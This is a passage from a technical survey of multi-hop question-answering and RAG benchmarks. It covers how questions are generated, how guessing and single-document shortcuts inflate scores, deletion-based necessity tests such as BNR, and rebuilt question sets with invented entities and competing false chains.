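The meaning changed slightly between the article and the question. The *Fortune* sentence begins "Back then, just like today", comparing an earlier episode with the present, and the claim drops this comparison. The question then treats the Fed as responding to the housing boom, whereas in the original sentence the boom came first and the Fed was fighting inflation. "Yes" is still the natural answer, but a careful reader could object to the first half of the question. UniEval could not catch the change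 in the question because it only compared claims with evidence.

In the final step, Tang and Yang read a sample of the questions and found them highly accurate, though they do not give the sample size or an error rate. GPT-4, which had also written the questions, then checked every one on four points: whether it used all of its evidence, whether that evidence alone was enough to answer it, whether the answer was a single word or entity, and whether the question fit its type.

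A question can draw on several articles even when one is enough to answer it. One question asks which platform links three articles, about policing AI copies of singers' voices, a dispute over "reaction" videos, and the app that young people use most overnight. The answer is YouTube, and a reader who finds any one of the articles can probably give it. GPT-4 could still approve this question because it uses all three.

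### The four types of query

GPT-4 had a separate prompt for each type of query, and the prompts largely fix what the answers look like.

| Type | Queries | Share | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | 32% | the entity the claims share |
| Comparison | 856 | 33% | yes or no |
| Temporal | 583 | 23% | yes, no, before or after |
| Null | 301 | 12% | insufficient information |

The 2,556 queries draw on 609 articles, of which 383 are about sports or technology. According to the benchmark's labels, 1,078 queries need two pieces of evidence, 779 need three and 398 need four.

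For an inference query, GPT-4 receives the shared entity in its prompt, with an instruction to write a question whose answer is that entity. This produces an intersection question, like the YouTube one.

A typical comparison query asks whether Nike's net income and the yield on 10-year US Treasury bonds both fell, according to CNBC and *The Age*. Net income fell from $1.47 billion to $1.45 billion and the yield from 4.80% to 4.73%, so the answer is "yes". A solver needs both articles because a rise in either figure would have made the answer "no".

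Neither type is a chain like the Namibia question. Tang and Yang use the term "bridge-entity" for whatever the claims share, but in these queries it is either the answer, as with YouTube, or named in the question, as with the Federal Reserve. So in principle, a system can find all the evidence in one round of searching, without reading one document to learn what to look for next.

Temporal queries often depend on when two articles came out. One asks whether the sports site Yardbarker reported an improvement in the Chicago Bears' defense after *Sporting News* highlighted one of its tackles. The Yardbarker article is dated 30 November and the *Sporting News* article 27 November, so the answer is "yes". These dates are in each article's metadata, not in the evidence sentences, so a system that stores only the text of the articles could retrieve both gold passages and still be unable to put them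 in order.

For null queries, Tang and Yang gave GPT-4 no claims. They gave it an entity that was not among the shared ones and news sources outside the collection, and asked for a question. One result asks for the first letter of the surname of TomTom's chief executive in a Bloomberg article, and the first letter of the company's home city in a Reuters article. This question does not resemble the other queries, and a reader can identify it as a null query from the source names alone, since neither Bloomberg nor Reuters is among the 49 sources that Poliakov and Shvai (2024) list for the corpus in *Multi-Meta-RAG*.

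Answerable queries name their news sources too, which Tang and Yang intended to make the queries realistic. Naming the sources also makes the search much easier. Poliakov and Shvai had ChatGPT extract the source names and any publication dates from each query, then searched only the matching articles. Every query yielded at least one source. The corpus has an average of 12 articles per source, so naming two sources can cut a search from 609 articles to a few dozen. With the same embedding model, the share of gold evidence in the top four chunks rose from 66% to 79%. People with real questions often wouldn't know which outlet had published the answer, and Poliakov and Shvai describe their method as specific to questions of this format.

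### What guessing scores

Comparison and temporal queries make up 1,439 of the 2,556 queries (56%), and the answer to nearly all of them is one of a few words. A question's wording usually shows which answers are possible. For example, a question that begins with "Does" calls for a yes or a no. Tang and Yang do not publish how often each answer occurs. If the two possible answers are equally common, guessing would get half of these queries right, which is 28% of the whole benchmark.

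Now suppose that the same system recognizes every null query, perhaps from the unfamiliar source names, and answers every inference query, perhaps from one article each. Its score is

(0.5 × 1,439 + 301 + 816) / 2,556 ≈ 0.72

So a system could score 72% without comparing two articles or putting two events in order. If "yes" is the right answer more often than "no", a system that always answers "yes" will do better. With "yes" correct 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 77%. Some tilt toward "yes" is plausible, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from claims it was given and would tend to restate them. All three yes/no examples above have the answer "yes", though three is too few to establish a pattern.

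*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) provides the closest thing to a measured guessing score. It tests Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on the full set of queries. The model got 49.0% right with no documents and 50.6% with ordinary retrieval, a gain of about 40 questions. The best of the more elaborate retrieval methods reached 56.1%. The model could not have remembered the articles, because Meta puts its knowledge cutoff at March 2023, six months before the first article, but general knowledge of famous people and companies could help with inference queries. The scoring was also lenient. An output counted as correct if the accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so one that contained both "yes" and "no" would be marked correct whichever answer was accepted.

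### Results from 2024

Tang and Yang's results are now mostly of historical interest. They tested eight embedding models and added a reranker, a second model that scores each of the first 20 chunks against the question. The best combination placed 66% of the gold evidence in the top four chunks, compared with 46% for the same embedding model without the reranker.

They then gave six language models the top six retrieved chunks and, separately, the gold evidence. GPT-4 answered 56% of queries correctly from the chunks and 89% from the gold evidence. The second test left out null queries, which have no gold evidence. GPT-4 was good at null queries, which raised its score in the first test. If it got all of them right, it answered only about 50% of the other queries correctly from the chunks, so the fair comparison is between roughly 50% and 89%.

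Some of the other models gained little from the gold evidence. Llama 2 70B rose from 28% to 32%, and Mixtral-8x7B from 32% to 36%. A system that guessed on every comparison and temporal query and got every inference query wrong would also score 32% on the second test. Tang and Yang read Mixtral's mistakes and found that it misread negated statements and often put events in the wrong order.

### Results since 2024

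Several later papers give accuracy for each type of query. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) compares plain retrieval with GraphRAG, in which a language model first turns the corpus into a graph of entities and relations. GraphRAG's "global" version answers from summaries of groups of related entities, and its "local" version from the details around particular entities. *SpectRAG* (Sahinoglu, Kazangirler and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, which links related chunks, with LightRAG, another graph method. The bottom row of the table shows the hypothetical guesser described above.

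| System | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Null | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with source filter (Poliakov and Shvai) | 95.1 | 38.2 | 25.6 | 98.7 | 60.6 |
| Google's PaLM with source filter (Poliakov and Shvai) | 92.0 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 60.8 |
| Plain RAG (*RAG vs. GraphRAG*) | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| GraphRAG, global (*RAG vs. GraphRAG*) | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
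| GraphRAG, local (*RAG vs. GraphRAG*) | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| LightRAG (Sahinoglu and colleagues) | 92.2 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| SpectRAG (Sahinoglu and colleagues) | 95.1 | 62.7 | 43.9 | 83.1 | 71.2 |
| Guesses yes/no, gets the rest right | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 71.9 |

None of these systems beats the guesser overall. On comparison and temporal queries combined, SpectRAG gets 55% right, and global GraphRAG has the best figure in the table, 60%.

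Sahinoglu and colleagues' paper is dated November 2026, but they used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers, so these scores do not show what current systems can do. A strong current model with a good retriever would very probably score well above 71%, since GPT-4 reached 89% with gold evidence in 2024. The table does show that an overall score of around 70% is weak evidence that a system can combine articles.

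Several of the temporal scores are below 50%, which is worse than guessing, most likely because the models declined to answer some questions. GPT-4 got nearly every null query right but only a quarter of the temporal ones. PaLM, with the same source filter, got a quarter of the null queries and nearly half of the temporal ones right. Global GraphRAG's results are similar to PaLM's.

The scoring favors guessing over declining to answer. Suppose a system has found too little evidence for a yes/no question, and the question is a null query with probability n. Declining is right with probability n and guessing is right with probability (1 − n)/2, so guessing scores better when n is below 1/3. Null queries make up only 17% of the null, comparison and temporal queries combined, so a system that cannot tell them apart will score higher by guessing, even though declining is usually better in real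 use.

Inference queries have the reverse problem, since systems can score high on them despite missing evidence. LightRAG retrieved only 66% of the gold evidence across all answerable queries, yet it answered 92% of the inference queries correctly. SpectRAG retrieved 92% of the evidence but scored only three points higher on the inference queries. Sahinoglu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the answers being short and often reachable from partial evidence.

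*PRISM* (2025) reports similar results for a system in which language models direct the search. Inference queries made up 43% of the queries for which the system missed some evidence, the largest share of any type, but fewer than 10% of the queries it answered wrongly.

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, had the same problem when they built a tool for diagnosing failures. Their systems often answered correctly from part of the evidence. They thought this might be because the questions were artificial or because the gold evidence left out valid routes to the answer. They therefore attributed a wrong answer to the search only if it had found less than 70% of the gold evidence. Two pieces out of three is 67%, so the rule allows a missing piece only in the 398 queries that have four.

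Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when they carry the benchmark's name:

- *Query-Centric Graph Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only the first 500 queries, to save computing time.
- *OMD-GraphRAG* (2026) leaves out the null queries, on the grounds that a retriever always returns something and they cannot measure its quality. The hypothetical guesser would score 68% on the rest.
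- *ParallelSearch* (2025) uses only questions that a system can split into independent searches. Its 7-billion-parameter models matched the accepted answer on 49% to 64% of them, depending on the method.
- Poliakov and Shvai count a response as correct if any word in it appears in the accepted answer. Taken literally, that rule would accept "The information suggests yes" for a null query, because the accepted answer there is "insufficient information".

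Tang and Yang acknowledge some limits of their benchmark. They kept the answers short to make accuracy easy to measure, and they suggest that later work allow free-text answers and use better metrics. They also capped the evidence at four pieces per query and tested only a basic RAG system, without agents that plan their own searches.

### TRIAD: a pipeline with a check for single-document answers

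Later pipelines aim to produce questions from any collection of documents, so that a company can test a system on its own files. Many of them first build a graph of entities from the documents, and many include no unanswerable questions. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, set out to do without the graph and to include unanswerable questions. They also test directly whether one document is enough to answer a question, which Tang and Yang's procedure does not do.

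TRIAD starts from a passage in the collection and retrieves similar passages from the database the RAG system already uses. A language model looks for a topic that connects them. If it finds none, the software looks for a candidate topic that appears word for word in enough of the passages. If that also fails, the software starts again with a different passage. Once a topic is found, the model writes a question and answer of a requested type: comparison, intersection, or composition (TRIAD's name for a chain).

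A second model, the validator, checks that the answer is correct, that the passages support it, and that the question needs all of them. It then checks each passage separately and rejects the question if any one of them is enough to answer it. The YouTube question would probably fail this check. After a first rejection, the generator receives the reasons and can revise the question once.

Brehme and Jatowt ran TRIAD on the passages from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, aiming for 600 questions from each collection. Counting revisions, the generator wrote 703 questions from the HotpotQA passages, of which 481 passed, and 723 from the MuSiQue passages, of which 478 passed. The single-passage check rejected 97 of the questions from HotpotQA passages and 74 of those from MuSiQue passages.

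They then read 100 accepted questions from each set:

- Answerability: the passages contained the answer for about 90% of the questions.
- Correctness: the accepted answer was right for 92% of the HotpotQA-based questions and 98% of the MuSiQue-based ones.
- True multi-hop need: 91% and 85% required more than one passage.
- Unambiguity: 92% in both sets had exactly one correct answer.

Between a tenth and a seventh of the accepted questions needed only one passage, even after a check designed to remove such questions. With 100 questions per set, the difference between 91% and 85% could be due to chance. Brehme and Jatowt report each measure separately, so it is unclear whether the faults fall on the same questions. The share of questions with no fault could be anywhere from about 65% to almost 90%.

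The validator also rejected some good questions. Brehme and Jatowt examined 20 rejections in each set and found that two were wrong in one set and three in the other. They preferred losing a few good questions to keeping more bad ones.

The validator's feedback can also make a question easier. One rejected draft asked whether "the actress who received an Academy Award nomination for Best Supporting Actress" had also won four awards for Best Actress. The validator correctly flagged that many actresses fit the description and suggested naming Katharine Ross. That removes the ambiguity, but also the step of working out who the actress is. Another rejected draft compared two animal breeds and referred to "the provided text". The revised version asks which of the two is the leading breed in Moldova, which a single passage identifying the leading breed would answer.

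To see whether the generated questions could replace existing ones, Brehme and Jatowt ran seven RAG set-ups on both. Relevant passages were much easier to retrieve for the generated questions. The baseline retriever found 91% of the relevant passages for TRIAD's HotpotQA-based questions and 19% for a sample of the original HotpotQA questions. For MuSiQue, the figures were 93% and 54%. Retrieval was probably easier because TRIAD builds each question from passages that a similarity search has already grouped together, so another similarity search tends to find them together.

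The scores were higher, but the set-ups mostly ranked in the same order. GPT-5 nano, for example, gave the most correct answers on all four sets, and Gemma 4 31B the fewest. The order was less stable for faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the retrieved text. TRIAD therefore seems better suited to comparing two versions of a system than to estimating how often either will be right.

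Brehme and Jatowt also avoid having to prove that the answer to a null query is absent from a whole collection, which takes a great deal of work. They call a question unanswerable only relative to the passages that the model receives, and they choose those passages themselves. In their test, each model got five irrelevant passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized more than 99% of the time that they could not answer, and GPT-5 nano did so about 94% of the time. Five irrelevant passages are an easy case. TRIAD can also supply one relevant passage and withhold the others, which is closer to a real search that finds only some of the evidence, but the reported test did not include that.

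Gemini models wrote and validated the questions and labeled the passages. The model that labeled the passages was also the baseline reader, so a weakness shared by Gemini models could have gone unnoticed. Brehme and Jatowt list other limits, including their use of a language model to grade correctness and faithfulness. They also used clean text, mostly about general knowledge, and have not yet tested TRIAD on the noisy, specialized company documents for which they designed it.

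## Checking that every document is needed

A model that answers a multi-hop question correctly may have used only one of the documents. In 2019, researchers began to test for this by measuring how well a model does when it can read only one paragraph at a time. Later tests remove evidence from the input of a model that normally reads all the documents, to see whether that model relied on it.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

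Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It used the language model BERT to read each of a HotpotQA question's ten paragraphs separately, producing a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached an F1 of 67.1, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8.

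People also do well with only one gold paragraph. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, HotpotQA's term for questions that link the two gold paragraphs through an entity. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4. Those who saw the eight distractors and the gold paragraph with the answer, but not the other gold paragraph, scored 82.1.

To find out why, the team sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

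- 27 needed more than one paragraph. One is about the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and the paragraphs mention several universities.
- 35 had weak distractors. One is about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film.
- 26 contained redundant evidence. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist and a pioneer of American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description adds nothing.
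- 8 were ordinary one-hop questions, such as "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?"

The other four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could fix the 35 questions in the second group, but not the 34 in the last two groups, which need only one paragraph whatever the distractors are.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that clearly required both, such as which of two writers was born first, the one-paragraph model did about as well as chance.

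Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that scored each sentence against the question without seeing the other sentences. The sentence that the better model scored highest contained the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions and 66% of WikiHop questions, compared with 5% and 7% for a randomly chosen sentence. For example, one HotpotQA question is about the head-office city of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to. A sentence in the passages describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. It shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without learning how the family and the group are connected. The percentages somewhat overstate how often a model could answer from one sentence, because a sentence may contain several possible answers.

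Chen and Durrett also tested a model that saw only the question and the answer options. It got 59.7% of WikiHop questions right, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. When they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, the model without documents scored 68%, two points below a model that read them.

### Planting misleading documents

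Stronger distractors should show whether weak ones are the problem. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that a reader could answer 26 of 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA by matching a few words of the question to the sentence containing the answer. They wrote a program to block this shortcut.

One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to work. The program copies the paragraph about that company, Tata Consultancy Services. In the copy, it changes the answer from Mumbai to Delhi and the company's name to an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". This doesn't affect a reader who starts from Warrier, because nothing links him to the new company, but a reader who just looks for a headquarters now finds two cities.

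Adding four planted documents per answer paragraph lowered a standard HotpotQA model's exact-match score from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96% of the cases where its answer changed from right to wrong, the wrong answer included text from a planted document.

Planting documents did not work for some questions. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* names both her and the producers. No planted document can change that without contradicting the real answer.

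Training on such documents raises the scores again. Jiang and Bansal's model recovered to 37.7 after training on planted documents. Min and colleagues instead chose as distractors the Wikipedia paragraphs that their one-paragraph model ranked as most convincing. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, then rose to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors. The retrained model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have used shortcuts that the new distractors did not remove. A fall in score after a change of distractors can therefore mean that the model was not trained on similar ones, and the benchmark may be little better than before.

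### Splitting the evidence: the DiRe probe

The one-paragraph results show that shortcuts exist, but not whether a model that reads every paragraph uses them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this that works on any model. The same team published MuSiQue a year later.

"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" uses the term disconnected reasoning for reaching the right answer without linking the pieces of gold evidence. Its example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model can answer "India" because only one passage mentions a country's independence. It can also list the passage about the start of the Cold War as a supporting fact, because there is only one, without comparing the two dates.

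To detect this, the researchers split the gold evidence F into two parts, F₁ and F₂, and run the model M on the question Q twice, each time with one part missing from the passages C:

a₁ = M(Q; C without F₁)

a₂ = M(Q; C without F₂)

They then keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence. If it is right, the model did not need to see the two parts together. For the India question, the model would confidently answer "India" without the Cold War passage and make a hesitant guess without the independence passage, so they would keep "India".

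There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n pieces of evidence into two groups, which is one way for two pieces, three for three and seven for four. The researchers treat a question as open to disconnected reasoning if any split gives the right answer.

For each question, they count the lower of the model's normal score and its probe score as the share due to disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a large language model for its time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted that share. A much simpler model had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from taking shortcuts. They also ran the probe on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and it attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning, as it should.

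Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran the probe on four systems with answer F1 scores between 71.7 and 76.2, and attributed 44.5 to 50.3 of those points to disconnected reasoning. They then retrained the systems with a method meant to separate out the effect of partial evidence. The points attributed to disconnected reasoning fell by 0.5 to 5.9 in three systems and rose by 3.8 in the fourth.

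The probe can overcount disconnected reasoning. It counts lucky guesses, which are common on yes/no questions. As Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, it also penalizes a model that connects the facts properly but already knows one of them. They therefore rebuilt the data so that each question has three versions, two missing a piece of gold evidence and one missing a distractor. A model scores only if it recognizes which versions have enough evidence. Even when trained to exploit disconnected reasoning, XLNet scored only 40.7 on the rebuilt data, compared with 59.8 on the original. MuSiQue-Full applies the same principle by pairing questions with unanswerable versions.

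### False chains for newer models

All these models had trained on HotpotQA and could have learned its quirks. Newer language models usually answer from a prompt, without special training on the benchmark. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested whether such models take shortcuts anyway.

Meta's Llama-2-13B also answered some multi-hop questions without getting every step right, though less often than earlier models trained on HotpotQA. Its F1 was 68.7 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on a set in which the gold paragraph with the bridge entity was missing. In another test, Bhuiya and colleagues asked the model both the whole questions and their separate steps. It got at least one step wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly. For the earlier models, the share was close to half.

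Jiang and Bansal's planted documents no longer had any effect. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 without them and 54.6 with them. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that no other passage refers to these documents. They therefore planted complete false chains, in which one invented paragraph leads to another.

One HotpotQA question is about the number of seats in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The procedure splits the question into two steps and changes a detail, here "home" to "playoff". GPT-4 then writes one paragraph in which the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and another in which that arena holds 4,500 spectators. The answer to the original question has not changed, but a reader now has to notice the word "home".

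These chains lowered the score of every model tested. GPT-3.5's score fell from 77.2 to 52.7 on average, and from 78.5 to 43.1 when there were four false paragraphs. GPT-4, which had written the false paragraphs, lost 14 points when there were four. The researchers discarded 13 examples in which a false paragraph contradicted the real ones, and people in a small study had no difficulty finding the right answers.

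A lower score shows that false chains mislead a model, but not that the model needed every gold document for the questions it still answered correctly. To establish that, researchers have to remove those documents.

### Deleting one piece at a time

Tao and colleagues introduced REALHOP, a method for rebuilding multi-hop questions, and in the same paper tested whether each piece of evidence is needed. They asked a model each question with all the passages, then asked again once for each piece of gold evidence, with only that piece deleted. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is how often deleting one piece makes the model fail a question it had answered correctly with all the passages.

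In symbols, let I⁺ be the set of questions the model answers correctly with everything present, and let Hᵢ be the pieces of gold evidence for question i. Let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without piece h, and 0 if it does not. Then

BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) Σ_{i ∈ I⁺} (1 / |Hᵢ|) Σ_{h ∈ Hᵢ} (1 − Dᵢₕ)

Take the three-hop MuSiQue question about the currency used in the part of the UK where Billy Giles died. The gold evidence consists of a passage that places his death in Belfast, one that places Belfast in Northern Ireland, and one about Northern Ireland's currency. Suppose that a model answers "pound sterling" with all the passages, still does so without the first or the second, and fails only without the third. The question then contributes

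(0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/3

Suppose the model also answers a two-hop question correctly and fails after either deletion. That question contributes 1, and the BNR over both questions is (1/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.67. Pooling the five deletions would give 3/5. The formula averages within each question first so that long chains do not get more weight.

Deleting text might disrupt a model even when the text isn't evidence, so Tao and colleagues ran a control in which they deleted a similar amount of background text. They audited five benchmarks with three 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

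| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, all passages | Accuracy, one gold piece deleted | Accuracy, background deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 300 | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 300 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |

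MuSiQue excludes questions that a 2021 model could answer by skipping a step, but the three models still answered correctly after nearly three out of four deletions. Their BNRs ranged from 25.2% to 28.9%. Deleting background text made almost no difference.

These rates are lower than skipping hops alone would produce. A model that reads only the last document in a chain, the one that contains the answer, fails only when that document is deleted. Its BNR is therefore 1/2 on two-hop questions, 1/3 on three-hop questions and 1/4 on four-hop questions, which averages about 41% over the mix of lengths in the 790 MuSiQue questions. The actual rate is 27%, so the models often gave the right answer even without the document that stated it. They may have remembered it, guessed it, or found it in another passage. Memory seems the most likely explanation for questions about well-known facts from Wikipedia,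 and it needs a separate test.

The HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA figures are not quite comparable with the one for MuSiQue. For MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues deleted a whole gold paragraph. For the other two, they deleted only the supporting sentences, and the rest of the paragraph could still contain useful hints. Both benchmarks also include comparison questions, on which a model can guess correctly without the missing evidence. Both differences would tend to lower their BNR.

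The last two rows are benchmarks with planted false chains. FalseCoTQA, from 2025, adds false chains based on background knowledge, in this case to MuSiQue questions. Plausible Distractors is by Bhuiya and colleagues. Both benchmarks have higher BNRs, but the models still answered correctly after more than half of the deletions.

### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

Tao and colleagues then used these results to design questions in which each document matters. They started from the 790 MuSiQue questions and changed each in three ways.

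The first change replaces the names with invented ones. A question about Alan Reed, the manuscript *River Notes* and the North Museum becomes one about Evan Hale, *Winter Letters* and the Harbor Museum. The relations stay the same, but a model cannot remember facts about people and things that do not exist.

Next, language models split some of the facts in two. For example, the fact that the Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters* might become one sentence that lists the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and another that gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The procedure aims to do this for at least half of the hops in each question, including the last.

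Finally, each hop gets complete competing paths. In the example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at the Harbor Museum. The new text adds that Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum. A reader who looks for any museum that displays a manuscript finds two, and must check which writer is the son to choose between them. In the stricter type of path, the false path first differs from the question at the hop it is meant to protect. In a looser type, it may first differ at a later hop.

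Models insert the new sentences into existing passages, and automatic and model-based checks remove questions with missing facts or a second valid answer. Tao and colleagues did not use the deletion results to decide which questions to keep. Keeping only the questions where deletion caused failure would have guaranteed a high BNR. Two people then reviewed 100 of the finished questions and accepted 98, with a third person settling disagreements.

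Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models' accuracy with all the passages ranged from 68.5% to 83.5%. Part of the rise could have come from a change in which questions the models answered correctly, so Tao and colleagues recalculated BNR on the questions each model got right in both versions. It still rose by 67 to 70 points. In the control, the models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers when background text was removed, but only about 6% when gold evidence was removed. When the models were wrong with all the passages present, roughly two thirds of their answers were the end point of a planted path.

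The same procedure raised BNR from about 7% to 89% on 81 questions from FRAMES. The sample is small and selected, and a model had to infer the steps because FRAMES does not record them.

### Which changes matter

To separate the effects, Tao and colleagues built partial versions of 80 questions. They removed seven because the original MuSiQue question or answer was faulty. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" All nine models tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is correct, but the benchmark does not accept it. Tao and colleagues looked for faults only among questions that nearly every model got wrong, so there may be more faulty questions.

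The results for the remaining 73 questions are percentages averaged over the three current models, except in the last column, where they are averaged over six earlier models such as GPT-4o.

| Version | BNR, current models | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| New names and split facts | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| The same, plus looser competing paths | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
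| The same, plus strict competing paths | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| Both types of path | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Introducing new names and splitting facts more than doubled the BNR and lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Even so, many hops were still unnecessary. The last-document reader described above would again have a BNR of about 41% on this mix of questions. If we assume that deleting the last document always made the models fail, a BNR of 57.9% implies that deleting an earlier one made them fail only about 29% of the time. The models could no longer remember the answers, but they could still skip steps, because the passages mentioned only one thing that fit the last part of the question. Min and colleagues found this weak-distractor problem in 2019. With both types of competing path, the same calculation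 gives about 85% instead of 29%.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a question needs all its documents, as the last column of the table shows. The competing paths cut the earlier models' accuracy by about two thirds and the current models' by about a tenth. But the current models' BNR rose by more than 30 points, so the paths changed how much their answers depended on the evidence, though their accuracy fell only slightly.

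### A wider spread on long documents

Models that score almost the same on existing benchmarks can differ greatly on rebuilt questions. Tao and colleagues took long documents from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark, and hid evidence in them for 216 questions written in the same way. The prompts ran from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The team tested 16 models on both the original and the rebuilt questions.

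On the original questions, accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 72.2%, a spread of 13.9 points. On the new questions in the same multiple-choice format, it ranged from 35.2% to 94.4%, a spread of 59.2 points. With free-text answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first at 82.6%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.5%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had led on the original questions, came twelfth with 29.5%.

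The original questions probably depended little on any one part of their text. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues removed a random fifth of each document three times. If a question depended on a single passage, that passage would survive all three removals with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. On LongBench v2, models kept 75% to 82% of their correct answers through all three.

A model could score low on these questions because it is weak at finding a few sentences in a very long text, at rejecting near-identical false ones, or at linking the true ones. A wide spread in scores therefore does not show which of these skills the test measures. The BNR on this set was above 96% for the three models audited, but they answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, so the figure is based on about 60 to 90 questions per model.

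### Objections to deletion tests

A high BNR shows that the answer depends on the evidence, but not how the model used that evidence. A model might fail after a deletion because it answers by connecting the facts and one is now missing. The gap might also lower its confidence, or lead it to accept a false chain that it would otherwise have rejected. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show whether a model used a hop internally.

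A more direct method is to check each step. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and intermediate answers that people wrote and experts reviewed, so researchers can see which step fails. But a model that gets each step right may still fail to combine them. In the tests by Bhuiya and colleagues, Llama-2-13B answered both steps correctly but the whole question wrongly in 25% of cases.

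A low BNR is also not enough to conclude that a model cannot combine facts. Suppose a model answers the currency question without the passage that places Belfast in Northern Ireland. It may have already known where Belfast is and used that fact at the intended step, which is good reasoning by most standards. Another passage may have mentioned that Belfast is the capital of Northern Ireland, which gives a valid route that the benchmark's makers did not list. Or the model may have ignored the first two steps and picked the only currency in the passages. BNR counts all three as the same failure of the question to require its evidence. That is fair for judging the benchmark, since in each case the correct answer does not show that the model read the missing passage.

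BNR also depends on the model and the set-up. A model that knows more will still answer correctly after more deletions, so the same Wikipedia questions should become less informative with each generation of models. Most reported figures come from one run per condition, but chance differences between runs are probably small, because the models kept about 97% of their correct MuSiQue answers when only background text was deleted. The main audit of REALHOP's MuSiQue questions deletes whole passages, including both halves of a split fact when they are in the same passage, so it does not test whether a model needs each half.

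Rebuilt questions may contain clues of their own. *ChainCheck* (2026) reports that models can score almost perfectly on judging whether evidence is sufficient and still be sensitive to how the test was built. In REALHOP's MuSiQue questions, sentences about invented people appear in passages about real ones, so a model could learn to spot the added sentences. This would greatly narrow its search but would not identify the answer, because the true and false chains are both added.

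The strongest practical objection is that the questions are artificial. Few real searches involve invented people, or a false chain that matches the true one in all but a single relation. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) also replace real entities and add false chains that branch off at different hops. They report that language models do substantially worse on it than on standard datasets. Such questions are good for testing whether a model can follow a chain exactly as given, but people who search real collections usually want the system to use what it already knows and take any valid shortcut. A model that does both well could score poorly on these tests. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not cover everything people want to find out.

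## Checking that the answer was not already in memory

A model that still answers correctly after researchers delete a gold passage may have memorized the missing fact. Developers train language models on public text, including Wikipedia, so a corpus that is never updated ends up in the training text of each new generation of models. HotpotQA's paragraphs date from October 2017, and the training text of every current model very probably contains the same facts many times.

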